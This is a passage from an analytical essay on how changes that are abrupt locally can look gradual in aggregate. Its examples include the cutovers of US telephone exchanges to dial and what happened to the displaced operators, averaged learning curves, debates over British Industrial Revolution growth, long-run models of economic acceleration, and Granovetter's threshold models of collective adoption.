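| One every four years, each over 10 years | 132 | 8.3 | 11.8 years |

If each city took ten years to convert instead of one night, the national standard deviation would rise by only about 3 percent. So when the cities' dates are this far apart, the national spread is almost useless for estimating how long the change took in any one city.

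In practice, cities that start later often take less time, because engineers learn from earlier jobs. This makes the covariance negative, so the national variance is smaller than the sum of the other two terms. Suppose the first city takes 20 years to connect its homes, and the last starts 36 years later and takes one night. The average home in the first city gets its water ten years after work begins, so the two cities' average connection dates are 26 years apart instead of 36. An analyst still needs figures for each city to see this.

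Every change is sudden at a small enough scale. Even in the second country, each home goes from the carrier's bucket to a tap in a day. Finding a sudden part of a slow change therefore proves very little unless that part is large enough to matter to someone. One home's connection makes hardly any difference to a carrier, but a whole city's conversion ends the trade there. Carriers, and most workers who can't easily move, have to adjust to changes in their local market.

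The formula works just as well for the steady overall growth that Field described, with sectors in place of cities.

### Telephone exchanges

The mechanisation of American telephone exchanges was quite similar to the change in the first of these countries. Originally, operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers connect calls themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit.

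Inventors had the basic technology for automatic telephone exchanges by 1889, and the first one opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. But by 1910 only about 300,000 of more than 11 million subscribers had automatic service, according to a history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. AT&T, whose Bell companies ran most of the network, did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators on 4 June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). The national change therefore took nearly 60 years from AT&T's first installation, or about 90 from the invention.

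A telephone exchange switched from manual to dial service in a few minutes. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) describes how engineers cut the wires from the manual switchboard and connected them to the new equipment, an operation known as a cutover. The company spent two to three years preparing for each cutover, since it had to get regulators' approval, install the machinery, hand out dial telephones and print new directories. Cities with fewer than 100,000 people usually converted all at once, but larger cities converted one exchange at a time. The change was therefore abrupt for a small city and for each exchange in a larger one, but gradual for the larger city as a whole.

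The date of the switch to dial telephones varied a great deal, even between neighbouring towns. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Across the Bell system, 32 percent of telephones were on dial by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940.

Much of this spread came from differences in city size. A network of 1,000 subscribers has about half a million possible pairs of callers, while one of 10,000 has about 50 million, so manual switching became much harder to manage as a city grew. Small towns gained far less from the machines and had to wait until the technology improved or the town grew. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that a city with twice the population of another was about nine percentage points more likely to have cut over by 1940. But local managers at two dozen operating companies made the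 decisions, and similar cities sometimes cut over at different times for unrelated reasons.

The move to dial was even harder to see in the national count of operators than in the share of telephones. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, an increase of a third in a decade when almost a third of Bell telephones switched to dial. Growth in the rest of the network more than made up for the jobs lost in cities with cutovers. In 1940 there were still 153,000 operators.

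### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross used company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the cutovers. They studied 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had cut over by 1940. They estimated the cutovers' effects by comparing employment changes in those 261 cities with changes in the rest, allowing for population.

They focused on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group that had done most of the work. In a typical city, the number of them working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after the cutover. The company still needed operators for long-distance calls and emergencies, but it preferred experienced ones, who were usually older.

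To find out what became of the women already in the job, the researchers had to follow them from one census to the next, which is difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married. They used family trees on FamilySearch, a genealogy website, to trace about 27,500 operators over a decade. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

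Operators whose city had a cutover were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later. Most operators left within a decade anyway, so this reduced the share who stayed by a third. Women aged 26 or over did worst, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

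The next generation did better. After a cutover, the share of young women in work changed by only 0.03 percentage points, although the operator jobs lost were equal to 0.66 percent of the group. But the standard error is 0.43 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval includes a fall as large as the entire loss of operator jobs. The figures for other occupations are more persuasive. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the shares in secretarial and restaurant work rose by 0.5 and 0.8 points. The youngest workers tended to go into restaurant work, which paid less.

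Feigenbaum and Gross use a 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau to show how hard the first months were, since a census taken every ten years can't. The bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and were earning less than before.

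### The same mistake with learning curves

Psychologists face a version of this problem when they study learning. Averaging the scores of many people or animals learning a task usually produces a smooth curve, and for a long time many took this to mean that learning itself is gradual. *Slow or sudden*, a 2022 review, traces warnings about averaging back to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted that researchers study each animal individually. But researchers were moving towards quicker experiments with groups of small animals, which suited averaging.

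*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (2015) explains how the error arises when people have to discover a rule for sorting objects. Each person may find the rule suddenly, but they find it at different times, so the average mixes people who know the rule with people who don't. Suppose ten people guess correctly half the time until they find the rule and are always right afterwards. If one person finds it each round, the average climbs steadily from 50 to 100 percent. Halfway through, it is 75 percent, although nobody performs at that level. The paper also repeats the psychologist William Estes's warning that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average.

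In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam systematically examined individual animals and found that their learning often looked abrupt. Harris, at the University of Sydney, later fitted curves to the responses of individual rats that were learning when to approach a food dispenser. Many started late, as Gallistel's account would suggest, but their responses then rose relatively gradually. He could explain the late start equally well if learning built up smoothly from the beginning but affected behaviour only once it passed a threshold.

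Individual learning can also mix gradual and sudden change. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 individual records from four cognitive tasks, each with 500 measurements. Several curves joined together fitted these records better than a single smooth curve. At the joins, performance typically dropped briefly and then surpassed its earlier level, perhaps because the person had changed strategy. The evidence therefore shows only that a smooth average is compatible with sudden individual changes. Researchers have to look at the individuals to find out whether such changes occurred. *Revisiting Hebb*, a 2026 review, makes the same point about memory for repeated lists, so the issue is hardly settled.

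A simple way to look for hidden steps is to line up cases by the moment each one changed, rather than by calendar date or first trial, and then average them. Any sharp step that was smeared out by different starting dates should reappear. This can go wrong if the analyst picks the moment of change from the same noisy scores, because choosing the point where a rat happened to do well will create a small jump even in random data. Feigenbaum and Gross avoided this problem by lining up cities by cutover dates from newspapers and company records, then looking for a fall in operator numbers in the census, an independent source.

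### One sudden part doesn't make a sudden whole

The opposite mistake is to see an abrupt change in one place and conclude that the whole change was abrupt, or soon will be. In the formula, a small var(W) does not limit var(T). Local newspapers had overnight changes to report, so a reader who collected cuttings about cutovers would find one after another. The reader could not tell from a single city's cuttings that the country would take until 1978.

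In 1940, when 60 percent of Bell telephones were on dial, the record of congressional hearings included a warning that the service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" in a few years. Converting the remaining 40 percent took another 38 years. Even at the pace of the 1930s, conversion would have taken until about 1954, more than twenty years before it was actually finished. The Second World War stopped installations for a time, but the remaining telephones were also disproportionately in small places, where the machines were less worthwhile. Early cases are often the easiest or most profitable, so they tend to be unrepresentative of the rest.

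### Do early cases give later ones time to prepare?

A defender of the gradual view can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that people in the second city can watch what happens in the first. If they have time to retrain, save money, pass a law or avoid entering a doomed trade, the change disrupts them much less than an overnight conversion with no precedent would. The staggered dates then make the overall change gradual in a sense that matters, even though each city still converts in one night.

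Whether the change was gradual depends on how the gaps between cities compare with the time people need to prepare. Suppose ten cities convert one after another, each overnight, and people need six years to prepare, starting when the first city converts.

| Gap between conversions | Years from first city to last | Cities with at least six years' warning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 36 | 8 |
| 2 years | 18 | 7 |
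| 1 year | 9 | 4 |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the cities still change on different dates, but none of them has enough time to prepare. Even in the top row, the first two cities get too little warning, and staggering the conversions doesn't help the first one at all. These warning times are also optimistic, since they assume that everyone notices the first conversion immediately and understands that their own city will follow.

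Lawrence's cutover in 1924 gave Lowell more than 14 years' warning, but most of the Lowell operators who lost their jobs in 1939 had probably been hired after it. AT&T's internal memos put turnover among operators as high as 40 percent a year. The warning could help these later hires mainly by influencing whether they took the job. A school-leaver in 1935 could learn to type instead, while a woman with fifteen years at the switchboard would have found it much harder to switch occupations.

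The preparation period gave each city its own warning of two or three years. If 40 percent of operators left every year at random, only 22 percent of the original staff would remain after three years. That is close to the fifth of jobs that AT&T expected to survive in large cities, so the company could in principle have avoided most dismissals by not replacing people who left. But the exchange needed a full staff until the last night, and departures weren't random. The women who stayed longest were those for whom the job had become a career, and the cutovers hurt them most.

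Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that workers with the least time to adjust and the most invested in the job suffered most, while later generations adapted better. This supports the gradualist's view that time helps. It gives weaker support to the idea that watching other cities helps, because a girl who left school after her own city's cutover could see that the jobs had gone without hearing about Lawrence.

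A direct test is whether cities that converted later coped better. The researchers found that the cutover had about the same effects on young women entering the labour market whichever decade it took place in. This doesn't support the gradualist view, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because the average effect on employment was already close to zero in the early cities, leaving little room for improvement. The main estimates for women already working as operators pool the 1920s and 1930s, so they can't show whether operators in later cities did any better.

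Warning also helps little if workers have no other jobs to move into. In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after cutovers. Some of these cutovers came after a decade of cutovers elsewhere, but there were too few other jobs for young women. Displacement also seems to have outweighed new jobs in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men. Early cases could even have been falsely reassuring, since an operator who had watched operators in another town find office work in the boom of the 1920s might reasonably have expected to do the same in 1932.

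The gradualist's argument is therefore strongest for people and institutions that can act across several groups or before they commit. A national government could watch dozens of cutovers before deciding what help to offer, and a young woman could choose another career. The argument is weakest for the first group to change, for people who can't leave, and for later groups if the first conversion already harms them, for example by letting one town undercut its neighbours. The decades between the first city and the last may give these groups no usable time.

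## Was the Industrial Revolution one sudden change?

Between about 1760 and 1830, British cotton spinners moved into factories, ironmasters switched from charcoal to coke, and steam engines began to drive machinery. Economic historians have timed this change for the nation, for single industries, for regions and for the whole world. Much of the difference between their answers comes from which of these units they studied.

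### Rostow's take-off

The American economist Walt Rostow gave the abrupt view its best-known form. In *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth*, he proposed that economic growth centres on two or three decades in which an economy and its society change so much that further growth is more or less automatic. He called this period the take-off, and dated Britain's to 1783–1802. In his account, a take-off required investment to rise from 5 percent of national income or less to more than 10 percent, and at least one manufacturing industry to grow very fast.

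Doubling the share of income that a country invests can more than double the growth of income per person. Suppose every £3.50 of new machines, buildings and canals adds £1 a year to output. The output of a country that invests 5 percent of its income then grows by about 1.4 percent a year, and that of a country that invests 10 percent grows by about 2.9 percent. If the population of each grows by 1 percent a year, income per person rises more than four times as fast in the second country.

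Simon Kuznets, who did much to develop national income accounts, was not convinced. His *Notes on the Quantitative Approach to Economic Growth* (1949) began with the choice of unit, the aspect of it to measure, and continuity. He chose the nation-state as his unit. According to Chicago Booth's *How Simon Kuznets Codified Modern Economic Growth*, he did so because states kept the data and because he thought a country's political system might affect its growth.

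Rostow used the same unit as Kuznets, so they could disagree about the facts. At a conference in Konstanz in 1960, Kuznets objected that no clear line separated the take-off from the "preconditions" that were supposed to come before it, and that the available data did not show the required jump in investment. In *Notes on the Take-Off*, published in the conference volume, Kuznets (1963) traced growth to the increasing stock of scientific knowledge and to institutions that let societies use it, neither of which has an obvious starting year.

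The missing boundary is the more damaging objection, because nobody can measure the length of an interval without knowing where it begins. The weak data on investment are less damaging, because better data might show a jump. Rostow, who was not a neutral judge, claimed in the 1990 essay *Coda* that Kuznets had modified both positions by 1971. Rostow's theory also combines a claim about the nation's investment with a claim about its leading industries, and an industry can take off while the national figures barely change.

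### How fast did the British economy grow?

In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British national output that seemed to support a fairly sudden change. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later produced much lower estimates. *Localized or Generalized Growth* (Pereira, 2010) reports their 1992 version.

| Approximate period | Deane and Cole: growth per year | Crafts and Harley: growth per year |
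|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 1780–1800 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 1800–1830 | 3.1% | 1.9% |

By Deane and Cole's older figures, the British economy was about 3.8 times as large in 1830 as in 1780. By the newer figures, it was about 2.3 times as large. If both series give the same size for the economy in 1830, the newer figures put the 1780 economy more than 60 percent above Deane and Cole's estimate. In the gradualist account, Britain was therefore already fairly rich before most of the famous machines came into use.

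But even by the lower estimates, the growth rate tripled in about half a century. At 0.6 percent a year, an economy takes 116 years to double, and at 1.9 percent it takes 37. People who call this gradual are mostly comparing it with Rostow's two decades or Deane and Cole's estimates, but it looks quite quick compared with the previous few centuries.

Much of the revision came from weighting. An index of industrial output averages the growth of many industries, so its author must decide how much weight to give each one. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew by 2,200 percent and iron output by 350 percent, while most other industries grew by 40 to 200 percent. Walther Hoffmann, who built an earlier index, had no data for some industries and assigned them the average growth of the rest. This in effect doubled the weights of cotton and iron from 6 percent each to 12 percent.

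If all other industries doubled their output and cotton and iron each had a 1770 weight of 6 percent, total industrial output grew 3.4-fold in 45 years. If cotton and iron each had a weight of 12 percent, it grew 4.8-fold. The annual growth rate rises from 2.8 to 3.6 percent, although each industry's output is the same in both cases.

### A fast sector inside a slow total

Correct weights can still hide an abrupt change. Imagine an economy in which a new sector produces 3 percent of output and grows by 8 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. Total growth in the first year is:

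0.03 × 8% + 0.97 × 1% = 1.21%

The new sector doubles every nine years, but it adds only about a fifth of a percentage point to national growth. If both rates hold, the size of the new sector relative to the rest of the economy rises by a factor of 1.08/1.01 every year. It starts at 3/97, and the new sector reaches half of output when the ratio is 1:

years needed = ln(97/3) / ln(1.08/1.01) ≈ 52

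| Year | New sector's share of output | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 31% | 3.2% |
| 52 | 50% | 4.5% |
| 80 | 87% | 7.1% |

The economy's overall growth rate rises almost sixfold in 80 years, even though each of its two sectors grows at a constant rate. The overall rate rises only because the faster-growing sector makes up a larger share of the economy each year.

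Real industries rarely keep this up for so long. A fast-growing industry usually cuts its prices, which limits its share of the money value of output, and buyers eventually have enough shirts. Still, the example shows that slow national growth is poor evidence against a sudden change in cotton.

### Regions and uncounted work

Berg and Hudson, in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, argued that national totals hide radical change in regions and industries. This is partly because of the weight each region or industry has in the total, and partly because gains offset losses. If one region grows by 3 percent a year and another of the same size shrinks by 1 percent, the total grows by 1 percent, just as it would if both had grown by 1 percent. As spinning moved into northern mills, women who had spun by hand in other counties lost their work. The losses and the gains were both part of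 the revolution, but they partly cancel out in national output.

Berg and Hudson also objected to splitting the economy into a small modern sector and a large traditional one. Workshops that used hand tools could still adopt new products, new materials and new ways of dividing work. Official records covered much of this badly and often omitted the work of women and children.

Crafts and Harley could accept everything Berg and Hudson said about Lancashire without changing their estimate of national growth. The two pairs do disagree about the traditional trades. If hatters, potters and toolmakers were also becoming more productive, technical change was broad, and the growth estimates may have missed some of it. If not, the Industrial Revolution came largely from a few industries.

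### Temin's test

Temin's *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* uses trade data to compare two accounts of the period. The older view, which he associates with the historians T. S. Ashton and David Landes, was that change had spread across the British economy and society. Crafts and Harley saw technical change in only a few industries.

Temin used a Ricardian model of trade, in which a country exports the goods it can make cheaply given its workers' wages. Suppose British and foreign workers earn the same and are equally good at making hats. British cotton workers then become four times as productive. Foreigners buy more British cotton, which pushes up British wages by, say, 20 percent. Unless British hatters have also become more productive, their hats now cost 20 percent more than foreign ones, and Britain should stop exporting them. So if Britain keeps exporting hats, its hatters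 have presumably improved too.

Britain continued to export a wide range of manufactures besides cotton and iron, and Temin concluded that technical change had been broad. His test was an ingenious way to avoid relying on the poor production records. But it measures British productivity relative to foreign productivity, so it can't show how much British hatters improved in absolute terms. It also works only if nothing else explains the hat exports.

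Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, built a computer model of the whole economy in which each extra farm worker on the same land added less food than the last. As the population grew, Britain had to import more food and export more goods to pay for it. In their simulations, technical change in cotton and iron greatly increased exports of those goods, but the need for food imports also encouraged other exports, so Britain could sell goods such as hats abroad even if hat-making had not improved.

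The simulation greatly weakens Temin's test because it shows that narrow technical change is compatible with the trade figures. But it doesn't show that change was narrow. A model with improvements in many industries might fit the same export figures, and Harley and Crafts had to make assumptions about how consumers and farmers would behave.

*The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014) gives some support to the emphasis on population. In its model, trade made little difference to British welfare in the 1760s but a very large difference in the 1850s, and population growth was one of the main reasons. A trade model that works for one decade may therefore work poorly for another.

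These trade studies don't settle whether the change was abrupt, because they are about how much of the economy changed rather than how quickly. A few industries could have changed slowly, or the whole economy quickly. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution* opens by saying that the gradualists had won the debate two decades earlier. That is a reasonable description of the argument over national output, but a cotton town could still have changed abruptly.

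### Countries that start at different dates

Comparing countries raises the same problem. The "Great Divergence" is the gap in living standards that opened between Europe and Asia. Some historians date its start to around 1300, or at least before 1500, while Kenneth Pomeranz and others argued that it began only after 1800. *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (2021) attributes much of this disagreement to the choice of territories. China had both rich and poor regions, so England may have been well ahead of China as a whole but less far ahead of its richest region, or not ahead at all.

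Robert Lucas (2000), in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, described world growth with a model in which each country has its own starting date. It has four rules:

- Every country begins with the same low income per person, which stays constant until the country starts to grow.
- The leader, Britain, starts in 1800 and grows by 2 percent a year from then on.
- A country that starts later grows by 2 percent plus an amount that depends on how far behind the leader it is. It catches up but never overtakes.
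- In any year, each country that has not yet started has some chance of doing so. Lucas let this chance rise over time.

In a small version of the model with fixed dates, five countries with equal populations start in 1800, 1850, 1900, 1950 and 2000. Each latecomer's extra growth is 2.5 percent a year multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's income to its own. The country that starts in 1900 begins with growth of 7 percent a year, because the leader is already 7.4 times as rich.

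| Period | World growth in income per person, per year | Richest country's income as a multiple of the poorest's, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.6% | 2.7 |
| 1850–1900 | 1.7% | 7.4 |
| 1900–1950 | 2.4% | 20 |
| 1950–2000 | 2.5% | 55 |
| 2000–2050 | 2.4% | 3.1 |
| 2050–2100 | 2.3% | 1.4 |

World growth speeds up until the late twentieth century and then slows towards 2 percent. Inequality rises for two hundred years and then falls. Lucas's own simulation has the same general shape. Yet no country's growth speeds up once it has started. The leader grows at a steady 2 percent, and every latecomer grows fastest at the beginning and then slows down. The world's long acceleration comes entirely from new countries starting to grow and from richer countries making up more of world income.

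Lucas assumed that countries start growing abruptly, so his model can't serve as proof that real countries do. By Crafts and Harley's estimates, Britain's growth sped up over several decades. Differences in when countries started growing are still a convincing explanation for much of the acceleration in world growth.

### One long acceleration?

On the scale of ten thousand years, the Industrial Revolution may be only part of a longer change. One group of models treats human history as a single continuous acceleration. Michael Kremer's 1993 model has a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and greater output feeds more people. In his model, for most of history the extra output went into a larger population, and income per person stayed near subsistence.

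These models use a simple equation, in which Y is the size of the economy or population and s and B are constants:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

If B is 0, the economy grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if B is 1, doubling the size of the economy doubles its growth rate.

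Kremer estimated B at 1.22 for population up to 1960. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the equation more realistic by adding depreciation and random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention. He fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and found a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, a doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. Without shocks or depreciation, if one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 683 and the one after that 467, so an infinite number of doublings would take about 3,150 years in total.

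Taken literally, the equation therefore implies that output will become infinite on a definite date, with a median of 2047 in Roodman's estimates. He doesn't expect this to happen and thinks the result suggests that the model leaves out something important, such as limits on natural resources. The infinity is a good reason to distrust the model's forecasts, but the curve can still describe the past reasonably well.

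Roodman shows that the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small waves around a straight line when output and the number of years remaining until 2050 are both plotted on logarithmic scales. On this time axis, the century from 1750 to 1850 is as wide as the four thousand years after 10,000 BCE. The straight line means that a single formula roughly fits the whole series, but the change could still have been abrupt for people alive in 1800.

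The model also fits least well in the periods most relevant to this dispute. Output growth was higher than the model would typically predict in the observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has moved steadily lower within the predicted range. The pattern is stronger when Roodman fits the model only to the data before each date. One smooth acceleration therefore explains why growth rose over the very long run, but it doesn't fully explain the Industrial Revolution or the fairly steady growth that followed.

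### Or a few separate growth modes?

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed that the last two million years of history consist of a few long periods of roughly constant percentage growth, separated by transitions. He called these periods hunting, farming and industry. As in the example of the fast sector, a small part of the economy is already growing at the new rate during a transition, and total growth speeds up as that part's share increases.

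Simply adding the modes together made the industrial transition too quick, so Hanson needed an extra mode to fill the gap. In his preferred version, he combined an old mode x and a new mode y with a formula that can make the switch faster or slower:

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. The higher a is, the closer the modes are to being substitutes rather than complements, and the sharper the switch between them. Hanson found an a of 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry. He suggests that farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques improved farming.

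He therefore describes the change to farming as sharp and the change to industry as smoother. His formula also gives the length of each change. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode rises from 10 to 90 percent in 4.39 / (a × the difference between the two growth rates) years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Length of transition | Transition in doublings of the new mode |
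|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 2,400 years | 2.7 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 430 years | 68 |

The "sharp" transition to farming took more than five times as many years as the "smooth" transition to industry. Hanson's description makes sense only if the length of each transition is measured against the pace of growth. A farming economy hardly had time to grow during its transition, whereas an industrial economy growing at full speed could have doubled dozens of times. Relative to a human lifespan, the change to industry was much more abrupt.

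The table also implies that the Industrial Revolution started in earnest around 1800 and has another two centuries to run, but recent growth doesn't support this. Hanson's model implies that world output should have been doubling about every 13 years in the early twenty-first century, whereas Roodman reports that it took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson's model and Roodman's therefore both lead one to expect a recent acceleration that has not happened.

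Hanson's models fit his 54 data points with an average error of under 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for a hyperbola. But his preferred model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has only two or three, so we would expect it to fit better even if history had been one continuous acceleration.

A third possibility is that productivity grew by steady amounts that increased at a few breaks. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. In his account, the yearly amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between these breaks, percentage growth would slowly decline, since the same gain is a smaller share of a larger total. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, also found that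 the additive pattern fits better than the exponential one. Hanson's history also has infrequent breaks, but at different dates and with a different kind of growth between them. Philippon's account covers productivity, not total output, so it could be right even if world output grew in some other way.

### Why the early data can't decide

Estimates of world output before modern times are mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess about income. Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BCE and earlier, and for the next ten thousand years he assumes that income rose in line with population. The population estimates are not independent either, because historians have copied and adjusted one another's figures.

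Errors in these estimates matter most for growth rates, which the models describe. Roodman uses a published guide to uncertainty that puts the possible error at 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700. If output in the year 1 was 75 percent higher than the estimate, growth over the following thousand years was 0.056 percentage points a year lower than it seems. That is a large error compared with Hanson's growth rate for the whole farming era, which is only 0.076 percent a year. Historians therefore can't tell from such figures whether the growth rate was constant, as Hanson's model requires, or slowly rising, as Roodman's requires.

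The figures for hunters are less reliable. Hanson's hunting mode depends on only two population estimates from before 10,000 BCE, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman checked the source of the second estimate and found an apparent arithmetic error, since its stated area and population density imply 9.65 million people. That is more than double the roughly four million in his own series for 10,000 BCE.

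Roodman avoided those estimates, but the ones he used instead, from 1960, affect his results just as strikingly. When he includes three of them for dates before 10,000 BCE, his model implies a 98 percent chance that humanity, starting a million years ago, would never reach explosive growth. When he leaves them out and starts in 10,000 BCE, that chance falls to less than one in a billion. He prefers the shorter series, partly because the development of language may have changed how technology advanced.

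Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, argued that the evidence doesn't support growth in proportion to size over most of history. The ancient figures are too unreliable, and without them the case rests heavily on the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution, which a single exceptional change could explain just as well. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly rejected a B of 1, when the important question was whether B is above 0, since growth still accelerates without limit at 0.55.

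Roodman is right about the mathematics, and his positive B is fairly robust. His estimate stayed between 0.49 and 0.62 when he lowered or raised all the observations, changing the earliest by the largest proportions. But a positive B doesn't establish a continuous acceleration. Suppose an economy grows by 0.1 percent a year for many centuries, then suddenly switches to 2 percent for reasons unrelated to its size. If it is ten times as large in an observation after the switch as in one before it, comparing the two gives a B of 1.3.

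Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair. The long series is good evidence that growth is far faster now than in ancient times. But historians can't tell whether it rose continuously or in a few bursts without reliable growth rates for the centuries before 1700, and they can't get those from population estimates with errors of this size.

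## When does dependence make the parts change all at once?

In most of the examples so far, each city or country changed on its own date, regardless of the others. But a unit often has good reason to wait for the rest. A shop gains little from accepting a new payment card until its customers carry one, and customers gain little from carrying it until shops accept it. This kind of dependence, where a unit gains more from switching when others have switched, is called coupling. It affects the decision to switch, unlike dependence in production, where the scarcest input limits output. When coupling is strong, a technology can improve steadily for years while hardly anyone adopts it, and then nearly everyone adopts it at once.

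### One missing rioter

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square where a riot might break out. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting.

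If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what the members of a group want from what the group does. He thought the same reasoning applied to strikes, migration and new technology, so an industry that never adopted a machine may have been almost identical to one that adopted it overnight.

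Chance can also decide the outcome, so two cities with identical populations could have very different histories. Granovetter considered crowds of a hundred formed at random in a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common. He calculated that 37 percent of crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 percent would contain one such person but nobody willing to be second. About half the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter.

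Real groups are probably less sensitive than this to one person's threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome more predictable. In the altered crowd, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might occasionally join after seeing only one rioter, which would let the riot keep spreading.

### When a smooth rise becomes a jump

A more general version of the model adds an incentive that affects every unit equally, such as a falling price. Let F be this common incentive, s the share of units that have adopted, and J the extra incentive a unit would have if all the others had adopted. A unit adopts when its total incentive, F + Js, reaches its threshold. If G(x) is the share of units with thresholds no higher than x, then:

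s = G(F + Js)

Suppose F rises slightly. Some units adopt because of the rise itself, their adoption gives others a reason to adopt, and so on. Let g be the density of G, meaning the share of units whose thresholds lie within the next small step of incentive, divided by the size of that step. The total response to each unit of F is:

g × (1 + Jg + (Jg)² + …) = g / (1 − Jg)

Jg is the number of further adoptions that each adoption sets off directly. Coupling doubles the response to a change in F when Jg is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when Jg is 0.9. When Jg reaches 1, the sum of these adoptions has no limit and the smooth rise becomes a jump. In Granovetter's original crowd, Jg is exactly 1 because each new rioter brings in one more, which is why a single missing threshold could stop the riot.

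If thresholds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation d, the highest value of g is about 0.4/d, so a jump requires J to be greater than about 2.5d. Units therefore change in one event when their dependence on each other is strong compared with the spread of their thresholds, and in many events when it is weak.

Suppose d is 10 and the common incentive rises steadily by one point a year.

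| Coupling, J | Years from 10 to 90 percent adoption | Years from 30 to 70 percent adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.6 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the bottom row, adoption rises slowly to 17 percent and then jumps to 99 percent. A coupling of 25 is slightly too weak to cause a jump, but the middle of the change still takes only six months, so someone living through it would hardly be able to tell it from a jump.

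Strong coupling also makes the change hard to reverse. With J at 40, the incentive would have to fall by about seven points after the jump, undoing seven years of progress, before most units switched back. Within that range, the technology could remain either rare or nearly universal. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling's main finding was that such situations may have several stable outcomes.

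### Can variety start a cascade?

One of Granovetter's results seems to contradict this rule. He modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot were normally distributed with a mean of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached 12.2. More variety in the thresholds had started the riot, and Granovetter could see no obvious sociological reason for this.

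The 2.5d rule shows whether a jump is possible at some level of incentive. Granovetter kept the incentive fixed and examined whether the jump had already happened. In his crowd J is 100, so a jump is possible whenever the standard deviation is below about 40. But someone still has to act first, and with a standard deviation of 5 practically nobody has a threshold of zero or less, whereas at 12.2 about two people do.

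The more uniform crowd can still riot. At a standard deviation of 5, the common incentive would have to rise by the amount that 13 extra rioters would add, and then the number of rioters would jump from 2 to 100. At a standard deviation of 30, the jump would happen at a much lower incentive but be smaller, from 23 rioters to 95. Variety therefore makes a cascade start earlier, but enough variety splits it into smaller changes.

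### Births, mobile phones and applause

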